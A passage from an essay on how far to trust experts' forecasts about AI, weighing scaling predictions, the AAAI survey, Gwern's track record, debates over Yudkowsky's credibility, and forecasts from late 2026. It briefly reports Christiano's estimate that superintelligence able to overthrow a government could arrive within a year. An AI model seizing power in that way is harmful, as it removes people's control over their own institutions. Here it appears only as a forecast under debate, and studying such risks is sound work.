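Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who know these terms from their work and were far more worried than the rest. Field had recruited most of them through the fellowship that funded the survey. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed replied.

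Field's survey also included a small experiment. He randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three warnings about technology or a Wired article as a control, then asked for their opinions again. The warnings produced no clear change. This is weak evidence that scepticism doesn't come mainly from ignorance of the arguments, since the passages took under five minutes to read and only 87 people got that far. Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so each side has some basis for calling the other uninformed.

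### Famous failures

Writers on AI risk often support the case against experts with older examples. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both cite Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and achieved it with his brother two years later. Ord adds that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, within a day of Leo Szilard conceiving the nuclear chain reaction.

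The obvious reply is that people remember these cases because the experts were so wrong. Nobody collects the cases where an expert correctly said that something was decades away. To learn how often experts are wrong, we would need a list of their predictions drawn up without knowing the results, and neither Ord's stories nor Kokotajlo's recollections come from such a list. A list like that would also include limits that held for longer than enthusiasts expected. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, his chapter of the AAAI report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that social scientists were already studying how to help truck drivers displaced by self-driving trucks, which then failed to arrive on schedule.

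The stories still show that a leading expert can be confident that a technology is far off when it is very close, so such confidence can't rule the technology out. Ord and Yudkowsky need little more than that to argue for preparing early. Gwern needs much more, because he calls experts' comments meaningless, which is a claim about how experts usually perform. For AI, the surveys by AI Impacts are better evidence than any anecdote because Grace fixed the questions in advance. The surveys recorded errors in both directions.

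### Which experts?

The people who were right about scaling were experts too. Sutskever, Amodei and Legg had all worked in machine learning for years, and two of them helped build the systems that showed scaling worked. Their success is a reason to be less trusting of the majority of a field, but hardly a reason to trust outsiders over specialists.

Gwern's best response is that this doesn't help the public, who could not have identified those three in 2015. We can identify them now, but they no longer agree about what comes next. Kokotajlo describes Amodei as expecting extremely powerful AI within a few years. Sutskever said in 2025 that the field had moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research, citing how poorly neural networks generalise.

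The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between rival specialists, and listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each side gives, and how well it answers the other
2. how many other experts agree
3. what people qualified to judge think of them, including their formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their past track records

Gwern relies mostly on the last two. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are a useful test of the whole list because they shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, but now disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio take it very seriously, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

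Neither credentials nor track record can show which of the three pioneers to believe. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* points out that all three kept working on neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the field was making little progress. That was a good bet, but perhaps made for a bad reason, since they were drawn to the networks' resemblance to the brain, which may have little to do with why the networks work. None of the three foresaw how fast AI would improve in the years before the essay. It concludes that the pioneers' views deserve more weight than most people's, but that nobody is an expert on the future of AI in the way that physicists were on the atomic bomb.

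Experts' financial interests help a little in judging their credibility. LeCun worked for Facebook while he was making light of the risk. But people can also benefit from predicting AGI or warning about its risks. A critique in Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions for an investment fund based on his forecast, and anyone paid to study AI risk has some reason to believe in it. Kokotajlo's case is more reassuring, because he risked losing millions of dollars in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

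That leaves arguments and numbers. Hinton says he changed his mind because, while working on a training method modelled on the brain, he came to think that backpropagation, the standard method, would always do better than such methods. A layperson can't check this, but can see whether LeCun has an answer to it. Surveys are so attractive because counting how many experts hold each view takes far less effort.

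### The AAAI survey as a test case

The 2025 AAAI survey is the poll people cite most often against the idea that AGI is near. About 76% of respondents said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* describes AGI as a general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition.

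Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475, although news reports treat it as one. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. Brooks warns about this self-selection in his chapter. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

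*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from late 2025, cites the figure as a reason to defer to experts. Its author lists the survey among several "silent alarms" that effective altruists are ignoring, along with Sutskever's remark about the end of scaling, and asks them to reconsider their belief that AGI is imminent. One commenter replied that people can call something unlikely and still give it more than a 10% chance, which would be ample reason to work on the risks. Another pointed out that people attach very different percentages to words like "unlikely". The author also acknowledged often summarising the result as a belief that language models won't scale to AGI, when the question covers all current approaches.

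The question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher who expected a new idea to produce AGI by 2030 could truthfully have answered "very unlikely". The result isn't reassuring about risk either. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 82% of respondents in the same survey thought that any AGI developed by private companies should be under public control, although 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place.

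How much the 76% should move anyone depends on how often a majority of researchers would doubt scaling even if it were going to work, and their record suggests that they often would. Most language researchers still doubted scaling in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Another of the AAAI survey's results has already begun to look doubtful. About 62% of those who answered its reasoning questions thought that a system would need to be at least half symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and logic, to reach human-level reasoning. Later in the year of the survey, DeepSeek achieved its Putnam result with a neural network that writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

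## Were those who expected scaling to work better forecasters overall?

*The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the deep learning boom "easily predicted", yet also says that nobody is on record as predicting what GPT-2 or GPT-3 could do. These statements are compatible if the first is about hardware and the second about abilities. But Gwern also challenges people who think AGI is decades away to say whether they predicted, in writing, "capabilities like GPT-3". Believers in scaling fail that test too, so any evidence that they were better forecasters must come from other predictions.

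### Gwern's forecasts of 2020 and 2022

The 2020 essay was wrong about how other companies would react to GPT-3. Gwern thought it unlikely that many would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and expected OpenAI's rivals to be too stubborn to try to overtake it until it was too late. This looked right for a few months. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, no other comparable model had more than 17 billion parameters. But by May 2022, Gwern was reporting in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling, and Google is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

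That follow-up contains about twenty forecasts, mostly for the next two years. Gwern later graded many of them in bracketed notes, and the page links to an outside evaluation from October 2024.

Gwern's "most important wrong prediction" was that the big companies would be too frightened of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for example to reorder search results, while start-ups built the striking applications. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its popularity "panicked all the giants" into competing. Gwern doesn't feel bad about this miss, because nobody at OpenAI or outside it realised how popular a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page would be. That excuse is reasonable, but a researcher surprised by GPT-3 could offer much the same one.

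| Forecast in May 2022 | What happened | Gwern's later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Big companies won't let the public use their models directly | ChatGPT set off a race to do so | Wrong |
| Video generation will be the next kind of media to fall | OpenAI showed realistic minute-long clips in early 2024 | None given |
| Mathematics might be the big surprise | AI reached top contest level in 2025 | Picked ChatGPT as the surprise instead |
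| Deep learning will take over the analysis of data in tables | Specialists still dispute it | "Largely true" |
| The largest vision models will resist images doctored to fool them | Researchers dropped the question | Not yet proven |
| Models will go on learning in use as a matter of course | Companies don't yet rely on it | Supported by research but not used in practice |
| No major progress in self-driving cars | Waymo was selling driverless rides in San Francisco by late 2023 | None given |

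Gwern predicted AI's abilities well but was less accurate about what companies would do with AI. He did better on abilities than the 2022 panel in Alexander's comparison, which answered a few months after he did. For example, Gwern had noticed that theorem proving might be "near a phase transition", while the panel expected research-level proofs to take well over a decade.

Professional forecasters did no better than the panel. In 2021, superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy on other questions, predicted that by June 2022 the best model would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had expected even slower progress. A good general record in forecasting was therefore little help here, though believing in scaling probably helped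 somewhat.

Gwern's list is hard to score more exactly because almost none of its entries have a probability attached. Many say that something "may" happen, and the one about mathematics begins "Perhaps". In the essay, Gwern describes refusing to give falsifiable numbers as one of the marks of the "voice of authority". Gwern's forecasts are much more specific than most of what the critics said, but anyone scoring them would still have to decide how much credit to give the hedged ones.

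### The early believers

In a 2023 online discussion, Gwern reviewed the records of the people the 2020 essay had praised. He wrote that everyone except Legg had been wrong about deep learning's prospects and timing, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things.

Legg expected AI to reach human level in the mid-2020s. He based about half of his reasoning on the falling price of computation and the other half on neuroscience. He thought neuroscientists were finally working out how the brain works, so that DeepMind could assemble an AGI from brain-like modules as the hardware arrived. Gwern says that researchers have since forgotten or abandoned most of that work, and that today's networks are based very little on biology. Even if AGI arrives close to Legg's date, half of his argument for that date will have been wrong.

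Moravec is rated "pretty good" in the audit, but Gwern thinks he played down the importance of training, overestimated progress in robotics and tended to give dates that were too early. Amodei came to the subject later and had published little. His view that a "big blob of compute" would be enough has held up well. But in 2013 he seemed to think that neural networks would not tend to have goals of their own and would be easy to confine to answering questions, which Gwern considers badly wrong. Another participant replied that language models had turned out to be mostly question-answerers, at least until companies trained them to act.

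Amodei's case matters most for the argument about AI risk. He was right about scaling but, if Gwern is correct, wrong about how easy the resulting systems would be to control. Anyone who had deferred to him in 2013 because of his views on compute would have been less worried about AI than Gwern thinks they should have been.

The believers' published numbers were also less reliable than they looked. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some readers extrapolated this to runs costing about $1 trillion by 2025, and concluded that the trend would soon end in an AI winter unless AGI came first. The true doubling time was more like six to ten months. DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022) also corrected Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, finding that companies had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained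 them on.

Gwern's extrapolation to human-level text prediction shows the size of the first error. Reaching that level needed 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 21 doublings. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, that would take until roughly 2027, the date Gwern gave while warning that most people expected the trend to break. If it doubled every six to ten months, it would take until somewhere between 2031 and 2038. Someone who fully accepted the scaling hypothesis in 2020 could therefore have put the same milestone anywhere across a decade, depending on which estimate of the trend they used.

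### The people who worried early

Matthews trusted the people who worried about AI in 2015 because mainstream scientists had failed to foresee scaling, but many of the worriers failed to foresee it too. In the same 2023 discussion, Gwern admits that he, Yudkowsky and practically everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at neural networks got the timing wrong. In 2008 even an enthusiast such as Schmidhuber could show nothing better than a win in a handwritten-digit recognition contest. Gwern adds, in Yudkowsky's defence, that his main objection to neural networks concerned safety. Yudkowsky thought they were black boxes that nobody could understand well enough to trust with great power, and Gwern thinks this is still true.

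Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the fullest case against giving Yudkowsky's forecasts special weight in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He wrote it after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel takes AI risk very seriously himself, but he argues that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time.

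His two clearest examples are old. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, his institute estimated that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

A third example, directly relevant to scaling, is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and building an AI that needed little computing power and could rewrite itself. When Hanson pressed him, he said that the world's economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", which roughly means data. Hanson hadn't foreseen deep learning either, but Garfinkel thinks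 Hanson's side of the argument fits the following decade better. The most prominent person warning about AI was therefore also wrong on the question Gwern uses to discredit the experts.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", and critics in the comments used this against him. One pointed out that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote up to 2001 and had presented the 2001 estimate as only a guess, and that a list of only failures would make any prominent figure look bad. This critic still expected sudden progress from a small group, and so didn't consider the 2008 example a mistake. Garfinkel replied that founding an institute because you think a new technology is about to kill everyone is hardly comparable to writing a silly school essay, and that the old prediction strikingly resembles the current one.

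Another critic thought that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. The critic argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making large claims. In the critic's view, listeners should follow Yudkowsky's general direction while correcting for his overconfidence. The reply was that exact probabilities can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case out of 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it makes a lasting difference in half of all cases, so a charity choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics needs more than a general direction.

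Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He stood by the charge of overconfidence. He also pointed out that the first person to take an idea seriously may have had unusual insight or may have become confident before the evidence justified it, which applies equally to the pioneers of scaling. Someone who is dismissive at first and then changes sides has at least shown that evidence can change their mind.

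### Does being vindicated make people overconfident?

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that the field spent decades hearing what neural networks couldn't do and then proved the sceptics wrong. They think its members therefore tend to dismiss the next sceptic as an uninformed outsider, even one who is right. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner treat the same history as a reason to expect the field to overcome the next obstacle.

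Their argument depends on distinguishing perception, such as recognising a face, from judgement and from social prediction, such as forecasting who will commit a crime or do well in a job. Success at perception is weak evidence of success at social prediction, because a photograph contains the information needed to recognise a face, while a person's file may not contain enough to predict what they will do. They also argue that years of work in areas like advertising, where mistakes do little harm, have made researchers too quick to call a problem solved once a system does well in the laboratory.

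Four years later, Narayanan and Kapoor's examples have held up unevenly. They wrote that people were "still waiting" for self-driving cars. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, although they arrived years later than enthusiasts had promised. That delay fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation that the last 10% of the work takes 90% of the effort.

They also mocked the idea that AI would soon make professions obsolete, and no major profession has disappeared. A Carnegie Endowment report on AI and jobs places them in a "patient" camp and Amodei in an "alarmed" one, and describes the outlook as uncertain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lends support to their view that a job is more than its visible tasks, even though he expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says it is naive to look at a system like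 GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work, because such models still lack basic abilities to learn.

The progress of language models provides very little evidence about how accurately crime and job performance can be predicted. Gwern's claim that deep learning has taken over tabular data doesn't settle the question, because a method can beat its rivals and still be inaccurate if the data don't contain the information needed to predict the outcome.

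Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of AGI has aged worst. They wrote that discussion of it had "lost touch with reality" and declined to argue with people who thought it was close, without saying what would change their own minds. That is very close to the tone Gwern complains about. AGI has not arrived, so those who called it imminent in 2022 were early at best, but few people would now call the subject fanciful. A more careful part of the article, where they accepted that general methods beat human expertise in areas with clear right answers, such as chess and Go, has held up better. AI has since made some of its most dramatic progress in mathematics, which is another such area.

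### Scale or new methods?

How much credit the believers deserve for that progress depends on what counts as scaling. Since GPT-3, companies have used the word for bigger models, then more text, better text, reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning. Clean scaling laws exist only for the first two, and they describe the loss on a fixed kind of text. For the other three, "scaling works" means little more than that spending more usually helps.

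Advanced mathematics is very rare on the internet, so a model that learns to predict ordinary web pages will pick up a great deal of celebrity gossip and forum slang before it gets better at proofs. Companies therefore pay specialists to write out solutions, or have existing models generate them, to make the skills they want common in the training data. This is a large part of why some small models now outperform the largest models of a few years ago, which someone who believed only in size would not have expected.

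The strong scaling hypothesis has held up fairly well, but not completely. Companies still use descendants of the transformer, and they did not need to build in the rules of grammar or logic that many language researchers had thought necessary. But predicting ever more web text was not enough by itself, and Gwern never quite said that it would be. In the 2020 essay, he described GPT-3 as "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI, and imagined a much larger model at the centre of a system that learns by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, including programming. In 2022 he added that people were using models in "extremely dumb ways", and that letting a model reason in words before answering, or training it on its own best answers, could be taken much further. These forecasts about methods were among his best.

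Sutskever's change of emphasis is notable because he once said that the field had lacked "conviction" that existing methods would work with enough data and compute. When he said in 2025 that the age of scaling was over, he meant that new ideas would be needed. The progress of 2026 does not show that he was wrong, because he had not predicted that progress would stop and, as with the Putnam result, both sides can claim the gains from reinforcement learning. The missing learning abilities that Patel describes also suggest that the poor generalisation Sutskever complained of is still a problem.

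### Forecasts in late 2026

Patel's own timelines have shortened considerably. He once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thinks this would speed up research so much that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

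He was persuaded by how quickly AI had improved in areas where a computer can check the answer, since much of AI research can be checked the same way, and by evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. He changed his mind openly, as Gwern wanted the experts to do. The change is also a reason for caution, because a forecast that moves by years in three months can't have been very secure and may move again.

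Some people who expect AI progress to be more gradual than Yudkowsky does are now almost as alarmed as he is. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted. He saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the gap between them was not huge, and that even a chance of about 20% warranted serious planning.

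The outcome of this one forecast won't settle much about whom to trust. Suppose a listener trusts the two men equally and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If the explosion happens before 2029, the listener's confidence that Kokotajlo has the better model of AI should rise from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. If it doesn't happen, confidence in Erdil should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

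Their forecasts for 2027 are easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. He also expects robots that can do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The experts of 2016 had expected machines to fold laundry by about 2022.
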